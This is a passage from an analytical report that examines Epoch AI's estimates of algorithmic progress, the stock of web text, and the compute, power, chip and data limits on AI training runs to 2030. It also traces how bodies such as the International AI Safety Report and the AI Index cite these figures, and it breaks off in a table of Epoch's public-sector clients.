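Both Epoch papers assume that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by the same factor for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. One of them, Neil Thompson, had also co-written the 2024 paper. They trained small models without improvements such as newer activation functions and measured how much more compute they needed. Together, all the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold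 gain at small scale, far below 22,000-fold.

Comparing the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, narrowed the gap. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels gave a gain of about 352× from switching from the LSTM to early transformers. Moving from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which divides compute differently between model size and training text, multiplied that gain by 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360×, though those two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The total is equivalent to 2.1× a year, which means the compute needed for a given performance halved every 11 months.

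On this account much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few old ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the point in two formulas. The usual model is

C = A × T

where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of algorithms and *T* training compute. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

In the alternative model, once algorithmic quality *A* exceeds compute *T*, better algorithms have no effect until compute catches up. During that time, a researcher who estimates algorithmic quality as *C* / *T* gets a number equal to *T*, which rises whenever developers use more compute, even if algorithms haven't improved.

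The estimated rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of a series of ever-larger modern transformers over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The same series has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. This undermines forecasts that multiply 5× growth in compute by 3× algorithmic progress, because part of the 3× would disappear if compute grew more slowly.

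The experiments don't establish how large that part is. The biggest model had only 29 million parameters, and the team extrapolated the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. Better tuning might have helped the LSTM, and the team ran no experiments on training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up at the time. If so, researchers with a fixed compute budget might look for and find different improvements.

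Ho now thinks existing estimates, including his own, were misleading about what drives progress. His best guess is that efficiency across all training improves 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, though he says this guess could easily change. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the difference. The 2024 method can't separate better data from better algorithms, so "algorithmic progress" in its results includes both.

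### How much text there is

Better data matters more if the supply is limited. Most language models learn mainly from text that people have posted on the public web. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the stock of this text with AI developers' growing demand for it. The figures here come from the paper's 2024 revision.

Epoch estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, that each page has roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that each token takes up four bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for uncertainty in each value gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The page count is the least certain input, with a range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

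Much of this text is junk. From studies of how much web text developers can throw away without harming a model, the researchers judged that between 10% and 40% is worth keeping. A developer can also run the same text through a model more than once, though each repetition teaches it less. They took repetition to be worth three to five times as much text. With the geometric midpoints of both ranges, the usable stock is

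510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

which matches the paper's own figure.

The researchers estimated future demand for training data by averaging two projections. The first extends the historical trend. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew 2.4× a year, with a range of 1.9× to 3.0×. The second is based on future compute. It assumes that a developer gets the most from a compute budget by using about 20 training tokens per parameter, so data grows with the square root of compute. In this projection, growth slows after about 2030, as money and electricity limit training runs.

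### When the text would run out

A simpler calculation comes close to the paper's answer. Meta trained Llama 3, released in spring 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. If training sets keep growing by a fixed factor each year, then

years left = log(stock / current training set) / log(growth per year)

For a stock of 400 trillion tokens and growth of 2.4× a year, that is log(26.7) / log(2.4), or about 3.7 years, which leads to early 2028. The paper's median is also 2028. The table varies the inputs, and its last two rows multiply the low and high ends of the range for raw text by the same 20% and 3.9.

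| Usable stock (tokens) | Growth per year | Years from spring 2024 | Runs out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 trillion | 2.4× | 3.7 | Early 2028 |
| 300 trillion | 2.4× | 3.4 | Autumn 2027 |
| 100 trillion | 3.0× | 1.7 | Early 2026 |
| 1,600 trillion | 1.9× | 7.5 | Late 2031 |

The extremes are close to the paper's range of 2026 to 2032, though this is partly luck, since the full model includes other uncertainties and the eventual slowdown in compute. The window is only six years wide, even though the stock is uncertain by a factor of 16, because demand grows exponentially and doubling the stock delays the date by less than ten months.

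When the supply of text runs out, training a model with the standard ratio of tokens to parameters would take about 5e28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the compute used for Grok 4. Many developers train smaller models on more text per parameter than is standard, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they used five times the standard ratio, the text would run out about a year earlier.

The first version of the paper, in 2022, separated high-quality text, such as books and edited articles, from low-quality text. It projected that the high-quality text would run out before 2026 and the low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. By 2024 other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web text could train better models than hand-picked collections, and had measured how far repetition could stretch a dataset. The revision therefore estimated a single usable stock. Because the two versions' dates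 describe different quantities, the 2028 forecast doesn't show that "before 2026" was wrong, and anyone who quotes either date needs to say which text it covers.

The revision concluded that developers would probably find a way round the shortage of text, and neither version predicted that AI progress would stop when the text ran out. In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling. Epoch later included data as one of four constraints in its 2024 report on scaling to 2030.

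### Other sources of data

Villalobos and colleagues considered several ways to add to the supply. Social media and messaging apps might hold around two quadrillion more tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying ten million people to type full-time would add only 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

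Models can produce text much faster. OpenAI's were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But repeatedly training models on their own output can make the text they produce more uniform and less realistic. Synthetic data had worked best where a computer could check the answer. AlphaGeometry, for instance, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from machine-generated examples. The researchers couldn't say whether synthetic data would work as well for ordinary writing.

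By 2026 developers had moved far in this direction. Epoch AI describes a shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks a model is meant to do. It says OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks scored automatically. Models learn in them by trial and error, so their attempts produce new training material. Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

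The 2028 date was always a forecast for web text alone, and it is now a weaker guide to when scaling might stall. Developers can run a training environment many times, but they have to pay for the compute and need tasks that a program can grade reliably. Nobody has published an estimate of the supply of such tasks comparable to the one for web text.

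## What did the 2024 report on scaling to 2030 argue, and how was it received?

In August 2024 Epoch AI combined its estimates of compute, chips, electricity and text in a report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s (twofold a year) or human genome sequencing grew around 2010 (3.3-fold). Epoch's researchers concluded that it was likely physically possible for developers to keep up that pace until 2030, and that by then someone could train a model with about 2e29 FLOP.

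OpenAI used about 2e21 FLOP to train GPT-2 in 2019 and about 2e25 for GPT-4, so a training run of 2e29 FLOP would be another 10,000-fold increase. The researchers suggested that the new models might improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-2. That would require extra compute to keep helping as much as it has so far, which can't be determined from the supply of chips or power.

The researchers considered four possible limits on developers: electricity, chips, training data, and latency, which is the unavoidable delay while chips compute and pass results to one another. The table gives their 80% ranges for 2030, assuming a training run lasts two to nine months.

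| Constraint | Supply or limit | Largest training run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3e30 to 1e32 |

### The electricity a run would need

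The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network nearly double that, and cooling and other overheads add a fifth, for a total of about 1,700 watts per chip. The cluster therefore needed about 27 megawatts.

Six years of growth at 4.1× a year would make the largest run about 5,000 times bigger. Epoch AI expected power demand to grow much less, for three reasons:

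- Chips had been getting 1.28× more energy-efficient each year, which comes to about 4× over six years.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which gives about twice as much arithmetic per watt.
- Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year, or about 3× over six years, and a longer run needs less power at any one moment.

Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

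27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW

which Epoch rounded to 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States drew around 20 gigawatts on average at the time, and even a large aluminium smelter uses only about one.

The length of the run is the easiest of the three to doubt. Tripling Llama's 72 days gives 216 days, and a developer that trains for that long can't use the better chips and methods that appear during the run. If runs stayed at 72 days, the same calculation would give 17 gigawatts. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and estimated that they would reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at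 the same rate.

### The electricity that might be available

For a single site, the researchers looked at companies' existing plans. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania, and press reports described a Microsoft and OpenAI project that might need 5 gigawatts by 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said a site for a 5-gigawatt data centre would be hard to find, but sites for 1-gigawatt ones existed. Northern Virginia, the country's largest data-centre hub, had about 5 gigawatts in total.

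A developer can get round these local limits by spreading a run over several sites. The estimate for this took several steps:

1. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts. At 15% growth a year, they would have about 90 by 2030.
2. Websites, cloud storage and other non-AI uses took up 37 of the 40. At 8% growth, they would need about 60, which leaves 30 for AI.
3. The company with the most AI capacity might have a third of it and devote 80% of that to one run, so a single run could use 26% of the total.
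4. A quarter of 30 gigawatts is about 8, slightly more than the 6 that the run would need.

The capacity left for AI is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small changes in the growth rates have a large effect. The table shows the calculation with other rates.

| Growth of all data centres | Growth of non-AI uses | Left for AI in 2030 | Available for one run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
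| 10% a year | 8% a year | 11 GW | 3 GW |
| 15% a year | 8% a year | 30 GW | 8 GW |
| 15% a year | 10.7% a year | 22 GW | 6 GW |
| 20% a year | 8% a year | 59 GW | 15 GW |

All of these growth rates are either in forecasts Epoch collected or within the range it considered achievable. At the lowest rate, a single training run could get only half the power it needs.

Sites that train one model together must exchange updates after every batch of text. Epoch checked whether distance would make this too slow, using a hypothetical 11,000-kilometre fibre loop linking the main US data-centre hubs. A signal would take 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates, far more than a run of 2e29 FLOP needs. The connections would have to carry much more data than a single network switch can handle, but adding switches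 and fibre costs little compared with the chips.

New power stations would be harder to connect in time than to pay for. A gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or an estimated $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon emissions, while the H100s using that kilowatt cost about $17,000. Building and running the necessary plants would have added about 20% to a developer's hardware bill in 2024 and might add 40% in 2030. But a new transmission line took about ten years, and new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, so the researchers assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts already expected.

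### Chips, data and latency

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 16 million H100s working for six months at 40% of their peak speed. Nvidia was expected to produce at most 2 million in 2024. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, could make 2 million with only about 5% of the capacity of the production lines it used for them. The shortages were in the memory that sits beside the processor and in packaging, the step that joins the two. TSMC was on course to more than double its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026.

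Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by between 30% and 100% a year. Over six years, the lower rate multiplies output by about 5 and the higher one by 64, which is much of the reason the range in the first table is so wide. The median estimate was that a single developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents for a training run, after subtracting the chips bought by rivals and those needed to serve users. That would be enough for 9e29 FLOP, more than four times the headline figure.

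The researchers took their estimate of available web text, about 500 trillion tokens, from Villalobos and colleagues. At the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training compute in FLOP is 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens. The 2024 stock would therefore support a training run of about 8e28 FLOP, while a run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. They expected the web to grow by half by 2030, which would almost close the gap. They also included about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which would add more than 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second of video.

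That figure of 22 is very uncertain. The researchers' range was 2 to 290 tokens per image or second of video, and nobody knew how much images would help a model to reason, so data had the widest range of the four constraints. The researchers left out synthetic data, but roughly estimated the compute needed to generate it. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step can produce text about as good as a model trained with ten times the compute would write directly. Generating a full training set this way would take about as much compute as the training itself, so a developer short of text could make up the shortfall by doubling its compute.

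Latency matters because some steps have to wait for others. A model processes text in layers, one after another, and adjusts its parameters after each batch before starting the next. Extra chips can't remove this waiting time, so the shortest possible training time is

delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would use about 14 million batches of 60 million tokens each to train a model with roughly 400 layers. At 400 microseconds per layer for each batch, the delays would add up to about 26 days. They would become a serious limit only for runs more than ten times larger.

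### Combining the four limits

A training run can be only as large as the scarcest input allows. Epoch AI built a simulation that drew a value for each uncertain quantity and found the largest run that all four constraints permitted. Epoch AI assumed that some quantities tend to rise together, since companies that invest heavily in chips, for example, would probably invest in electricity too. This makes the result more optimistic than it would be if the quantities varied independently, because a shortage of just one input becomes less likely.

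The researchers expected electricity to run short first, then chips. But they thought the power supply might be easier to expand than chip production, because the United States had added a net 250 gigawatts of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, while only a few companies could make advanced chips.

The report's introduction describes the GPT-4-sized jump as "very likely possible" by 2030, but its summary calls runs of about 2e29 FLOP "likely possible". The weaker wording fits the numbers better, because the low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data are all below 2e29, and a serious shortage of any one of them would prevent the run.

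### Whose forecasts went in

The report based much of its estimate of supply on the industry's own forecasts. Goldman Sachs projected that data centres' electricity use would grow 15% a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, considered the same rate in a scenario of rapid AI growth. Of two Virginia utilities, Dominion expected 10–15% and NOVEC expected 17%. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, supplied figures for existing capacity and the share AI was using. For chips, the report relied partly on growth forecasts from TSMC and AMD, which sell them.

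An analyst who cites Goldman Sachs and Epoch as two sources for rapid growth in electricity supply is therefore partly counting the same evidence twice. Utilities plan for the power that customers request, so if data-centre companies request more than they end up using, the utilities' plans would be too high, and so would both the Goldman Sachs and Epoch estimates.

The estimate that a run would need 6 gigawatts of electricity is more independent, because Epoch calculated it from its own data on training compute, chip efficiency and run length. It can therefore serve as a separate check on other forecasts of AI's power demand. Epoch also argued that its use of the industry forecasts was cautious, because they predicted how much supply would grow, and a determined buyer might get more. That argument is reasonable if the forecasts are sound, but it doesn't help if they are too high.

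### Would anyone pay?

The researchers said that whether companies would spend the money was "ultimately outside the scope of this article", but they did estimate the cost. A three-month run would need 30 million H100-equivalents. If chips improved by 44% a year and their prices rose by 10%, the run would take about 3.4 million chips in 2030 at around $53,000 each, or $180 billion in total, which Epoch AI rounded to $200 billion. A run twice as long would need about half as much hardware.

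They thought it at least plausible that someone would pay. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace even a small part of their labour might justify trillions of dollars of investment. They suggested that one sign would be a model such as GPT-5 bringing in more than $20 billion in its first year. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $13 billion in August 2025, the month of GPT-5's release, to over $40 billion a year later. If revenue grew steadily, OpenAI took in roughly $24 billion over that year, which is above the $20 billion mark, though some of it came from other models.

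### From feasible to likely

The report's main conclusion was that developers could train such models if they were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI has sometimes left out that condition. Its review of 2025 described the bottlenecks it had examined as "likely to be surmountable", which is still a statement about what is possible. A paragraph about rising compute, costs and power on Epoch's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, ends with the sentence "These trends appear set to continue through 2030." Someone who reads only that sentence would take it as a forecast.

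Others go further when they reuse the data. The writer Dror Poleg publishes a chart of the largest known training run, based on Epoch's database, with the caption "Frontier-model training compute continues to grow exponentially rather than linearly." The chart shows a running maximum, so the line can't fall and stays flat when no new record appears. The caption describes the period since 2010 well, but "continues" is harder to justify for any year without a new record.

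The report was also praised for its foresight. One reader, who had cited it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a 2025 paper on how long a task AI models can finish, wrote a year later that it seemed to be holding up and that its warning about electricity had come before the 2025 boom in energy stocks. The boom supports the report's choice of power as the first bottleneck. It is weaker evidence that a training run of 2e29 FLOP is achievable, since investors might bid up energy companies because they expect power to be scarce.

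Sceptics of scaling had a different objection. Journalists reported that researchers at leading AI companies were getting less improvement from larger models than they had expected, and people began to say that scaling was "hitting a wall". If that were true, developers would have little reason to build the largest run they could. Epoch's researchers replied in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, by separating several claims:

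- **The scaling laws have broken down**, so more compute no longer makes models better at predicting text. They found little public evidence of this.
- **Models predict text better but improve less at useful tasks.** Here they pointed to GPT-4.5, which scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on a test of graduate-level science questions. A tenfold increase in compute had typically added 14%.
- **Each further increase is harder to achieve**, because money, power and chips are all limited. They agreed with this, but thought the obstacles manageable until 2030.
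- **Developers will stop scaling training** because they get more from letting a model reason for longer when it answers. They expected both kinds of compute to grow together, since a better-trained model makes better use of its reasoning time.

GPT-4.5 was also newer than the model it was compared with, so better data and methods may explain some of its lead. Across many models, differences in training compute accounted for less than half of the variation in scores on that test. The comparison suggests that progress has not stopped completely, but a modest fall in the returns to scaling could easily go unnoticed.

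### What *AI in 2030* added

Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, though the report states that its conclusions are the authors' own. It extended the trends to 2030 and used them to forecast what AI would do in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. The 2024 report was about what was possible, whereas *AI in 2030* predicted that "the likeliest outcome is that present trends mostly continue".

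| | 2024 report | *AI in 2030* (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in training compute | About 4× a year | 4–5× a year |
| Largest run by 2030 | 2e29 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP |
| Power for that run | About 6 GW | About 10 GW |
| Cost of the hardware | About $200 billion | About $200 billion |
| Claim | Feasible if someone pays | The likeliest outcome |

The second report describes a smaller training run than the 2024 report but expects it to draw more power, mainly because the researchers no longer expected runs to get much longer. They noted reports that training times had settled at around two months. If runs don't get longer, the 2024 method gives about 8 or 9 gigawatts for a run of 1e29 FLOP, close to the second report's figure.

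The researchers also described the largest training run of 2030, at about 1e29 FLOP, as 1,000 times bigger than those of 2025. That implies 2025 runs of about 1e26 FLOP, but Epoch estimates that Grok 4, released two months before the report, used about 5e26. The 2030 run would be only 200 times larger than that.

Epoch AI named investment as the largest uncertainty but argued that it would keep growing. The leading developers' revenue had been rising two- to threefold a year, a pace that would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and companies had already planned enough large clusters to stay on trend until 2028.

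In this reasoning, investment pays for compute, compute improves the models, and better models bring in the revenue that justifies more investment. Each step may well hold, but each depends on the others, so the forecasts for investment, compute and capabilities aren't three separate reasons to expect growth. If a new generation of models sold poorly, for instance, all three forecasts would be too high.

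### The argument that compute growth would slow

In the same month, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho came to a different conclusion in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. They argued that investors would want to see what one round of spending had earned before paying for the next, and that each round would take longer than the last. They didn't think developers would run out of chips or power.

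The delay comes from the lead time, meaning the time between planning a project and using the finished model. It grows with the size of the investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
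| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, they expected it to reach that level around 2035.

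The five-year difference is only a rough guide. It requires the delays to build up from one round to the next, because one extra year for each tenfold increase would add only about two years. Elsewhere in the essay, the authors put the extra time at eight months instead of a year, and say that four months is also plausible.

They gave several reasons they might be wrong. xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. Investors might also learn to predict returns from test results without waiting for sales, or a government might pay for everything in advance.

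Epoch published both pieces, but the slowdown essay appeared in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, and Epoch states on the newsletter's page that posts reflect their authors' views and not necessarily its own. Edelman and Ho were also mainly describing a company's total stock of compute rather than the size of its training runs. They thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, as developers moved compute from other uses into training. Continued growth in training runs until about September 2027 would therefore be consistent with both forecasts.

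They disagree about how long investors will pay without seeing results. *AI in 2030* noted that people can invest long before the returns arrive. Edelman and Ho pointed to Sam Altman's 2024 attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which investors and chipmakers met with disbelief.

### The record by late 2026

The largest known training runs were ahead of the 2024 report's trend at first but have since fallen behind it. Extending the trend from Llama 3.1 gives about 1.6e26 FLOP for July 2025, the month xAI released Grok 4, which was trained with three times as much compute. By the end of 2026 the trend reaches about 1.2e27 FLOP, more than double Grok 4's total, and Epoch's 2026 summary lists no run larger than Grok 4. To get from Grok 4's level to 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, developers would have to increase training compute about 4.5× a year from now on. That is slightly faster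 than the growth the report assumed, but within Epoch's current range for the trend.

Larger training runs may have gone unreported, so data centres are a better test of the report's forecast. In November 2026 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI site, with a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In September Epoch had put the site's power capacity at about 946 megawatts, close to the low end of the 1 to 5 gigawatts that the 2024 report gave for a single site in 2030. If the owner used the whole site for one training run, at 40% of peak speed with 8-bit numbers, the run could reach about 2e28 FLOP in six months. That is almost 40 times Grok 4's training compute and a tenth of the report's figure for 2030. Companies have already built sites that could support much larger runs than any they are known to have done.

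Chip efficiency has also improved faster than the report assumed. Colossus 2 needs roughly 630 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1,700 for the H100 clusters of 2024, an improvement of about 2.7×. The report's trend of 1.28× a year would have given 1.8× by now. The comparison is approximate because the power and computing figures come from different months.

The next large step is Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Hyperion is still a plan, and Edelman and Ho, in their essay, put its expected completion at late 2029 or 2030. A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 16 million H100-equivalents. For one site to have that many by mid-2030, the capacity of the largest site would have to grow about 1.8× a year after Hyperion, compared with 3.3× a year since August 2024. Developers could also link several smaller sites.

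The 2024 estimate of total power for AI now looks too low. The researchers expected American AI data centres to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. By November 2026 the sites in Epoch's database could already draw 19.6 gigawatts. Some of those sites are abroad, but in September the database still covered less than half of the world's AI compute, so the total must be considerably higher. The largest sites remain American. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

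Money hasn't run short so far. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection. Epoch AI found in November that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 3× a year and Anthropic's about 4×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These growth rates are higher than the 2.2× that Edelman and Ho used for OpenAI, and the slowdown isn't visible in them yet. But a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so today's construction reflects investors' decisions from 2024 or 2025.

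The 2024 report probably overestimated how much of the world's AI compute one developer could use. It assumed that a single training run might take 26% of the total, with a range of 16% to 40%. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% for all its work, including research and serving users. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put the share of a single frontier training run at about 2.5%.

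Because this share is so small, training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips, but only for a limited time. If training compute grows 4.5× a year and total compute grows 2.3×, the rate given in *AI in 2030*, a training run's share would rise from 2.5% in 2025 to 26% by early 2029. If total compute keeps tripling each year, as it did in 2025, the share would not reach 26% until after 2030.

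## How do governments and international bodies use the figures?

Officials can cite Epoch's figures in a report, pay its staff for research or advice, or write a rule whose design depends on the data. A citation shows only that a writer found a number useful. A contract shows that an agency thought the expertise was worth paying for, but not how it used the advice. A rule would be the best evidence of influence, if someone can trace its design to the data.

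### The international safety reports

A series of scientific assessments, written by independent experts for policymakers, draws heavily on Epoch's work. The series consists of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The latest had more than 100 writers and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. All three reports give yearly growth rates for the main inputs to AI models.

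| Growth per year | Interim report | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 4× | 4× | 5× |
| Training data | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5–3× | 3×, with "higher uncertainty" | 2–6× |

The 2026 edition takes all three rates from Epoch's research. It cites Epoch's trends dashboard and a 2024 article by Epoch staff for compute, Ho and colleagues' 2024 study for efficiency, and the paper by Villalobos and colleagues for data. Epoch or its researchers produced at least 14 of the roughly 90 new references in the section on capabilities by 2030. These include the sources for a chart of AI companies' revenue and for the estimate that a frontier training run costs about $500 million in compute.

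The writers use these figures to argue that training compute can keep growing exponentially until about 2030. The argument comes largely from Epoch's 2024 scaling report. Like that report, they expect chip production to allow the growth if investment continues, and they add that nobody knows whether investment will continue. The 2025 edition also included a chart of Epoch's four constraints, with a warning that the overall estimates were uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

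The 2026 edition also contains four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. In one, rapid progress continues, and in another it slows. The OECD cites Epoch's 2024 report in both, once for the finding that compute could keep growing and once for the bottlenecks that might stop it. Readers therefore can't infer from these citations alone which future Epoch considers more likely.

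### What happens to the ranges

The growth rate given for compute rose from 4× a year in the 2025 edition to 5× in the 2026 edition. This change may reflect a move from one end of a range to the other rather than a speed-up by developers, since one of the two Epoch works cited for the newer figure has "4-5x per Year" in its title.

The 2026 edition also contains two different forecasts for 2030, with no explanation for the difference. According to the summary, training compute could grow 125-fold without reaching hard limits on energy, chips or data. According to the main text, it would grow roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continued. Since 125 is 5³ and 3,125 is 5⁵, the figures look like three and five years of fivefold annual growth. Starting from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, the first forecast leads to about 6e28 FLOP and the second to 1.5e30, more than seven times the run that Epoch considered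 feasible in its 2024 report.

Ho and colleagues gave a range of 1.8× to 6.3× a year for past progress in algorithmic efficiency. The summary presents this range, which expressed uncertainty about the past, as a projection that training methods will use compute two to six times more efficiently each year.

The main text describes the uncertainty correctly but gets its consequence wrong. It says that progress at the upper bound of 6× a year would let developers match a given capability with 10–100× less compute by 2030. Four years at that rate would give about 1,300× less, while a saving of 10–100× is closer to what 2× or 3× a year would produce. An official who used the text's figure to design a rule around training compute would therefore underestimate how quickly efficient models could fall below the rule's threshold. The range may also be too narrow, because Ho's recalculated interval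 is much wider.

The 2025 and 2026 editions both include a chart of Epoch's compute estimates. According to the 2025 caption, the estimates should be accurate within a factor of two, or within a factor of five for recent undisclosed models such as GPT-4. The 2026 caption omits the margin of error, although leading developers had become more secretive. Even the 2025 caption was optimistic by the standards of Epoch's database, where the best grade allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction.

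The safety report's 2025 edition may also have used an estimate of power supply as an estimate of demand. It says the largest training runs of 2030 will need 1–5 gigawatts. In Epoch's 2024 report, that range was the power a single site might be able to supply, while the largest run would need about 6 gigawatts. The safety report cites no source for its range, so the match could be a coincidence. The next year's edition puts the need at 4–16 gigawatts.

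### The IEA and the Federal Reserve

Epoch AI's list of notable mentions gives the titles of the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Energy and AI* and the Federal Reserve note *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, but not the figures they used. The Federal Reserve publishes such notes as the views of its staff, so a note that relied heavily on Epoch's data would still not be a policy decision.

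The chapter *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* in the IEA's report includes a chart titled "Notable AI model training compute, 2014-2024". "Notable" is Epoch's own category, which suggests that the data came from its database, though the title doesn't prove it. The chapter presents the growth of AI models as background. Its main energy figures measure other things, such as data centres' share of the world's electricity use, which was 1.5% in 2024. The IEA expects AI's energy demand to depend partly on how quickly people adopt the technology, which a chart of training compute can't show.

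### The AI Index

Epoch's figures also reach officials through the AI Index, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The institute says that governments around the world rely on the survey. Epoch supplied data for the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, and the AI Index has also paid Epoch for research, including a joint report on the cost of AI development.

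Most of the opening sections on models and computing hardware use Epoch's data. They report that American organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35. They give the world's AI computing capacity as 17.1 million H100-equivalents and the power capacity of AI data centres as 29.6 gigawatts.

The editors describe the set of models as a manual selection and "not a census", and they caution in a footnote that the chip figures come from revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. They present Epoch's dates for running out of text, 2026 to 2032, as one set of projections under certain assumptions. But the list of chapter highlights, which a busy official is more likely to read, gives the 59 models, the 17.1 million H100-equivalents and the 29.6 gigawatts without these warnings.

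The total for chips also looks out of date. In the chart behind it, capacity grows by 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 and by only 0.5 million in the fourth. The fourth-quarter data were probably incomplete when the editors copied them. In March 2026, a month before the AI Index came out, Epoch was using a figure of 20.2 million for the end of 2025, about 18% higher. The power figure shows a similar slowdown in the fourth quarter, so it is probably too low as well.

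The chapter's overview also states that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. This drop may be partly due to how models are selected. A smaller model can take years to collect the citations or users that make it notable, so counts for recent years start low. For this reason, Epoch AI attributed an earlier decline in the number of notable models with compute estimates mostly to gaps in its data. Stanford HAI notes, again in a footnote, that Epoch keeps adding models and that yearly totals change between editions.

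### Paid advice and briefings

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its larger clients, and its review of 2025 names others. Between them, they mention four public bodies:

| Public body | Role | Work for which it paid Epoch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The ministry responsible for AI policy | Consultations, 2024/25 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests advanced AI models for the government | Consultations, 2025 |
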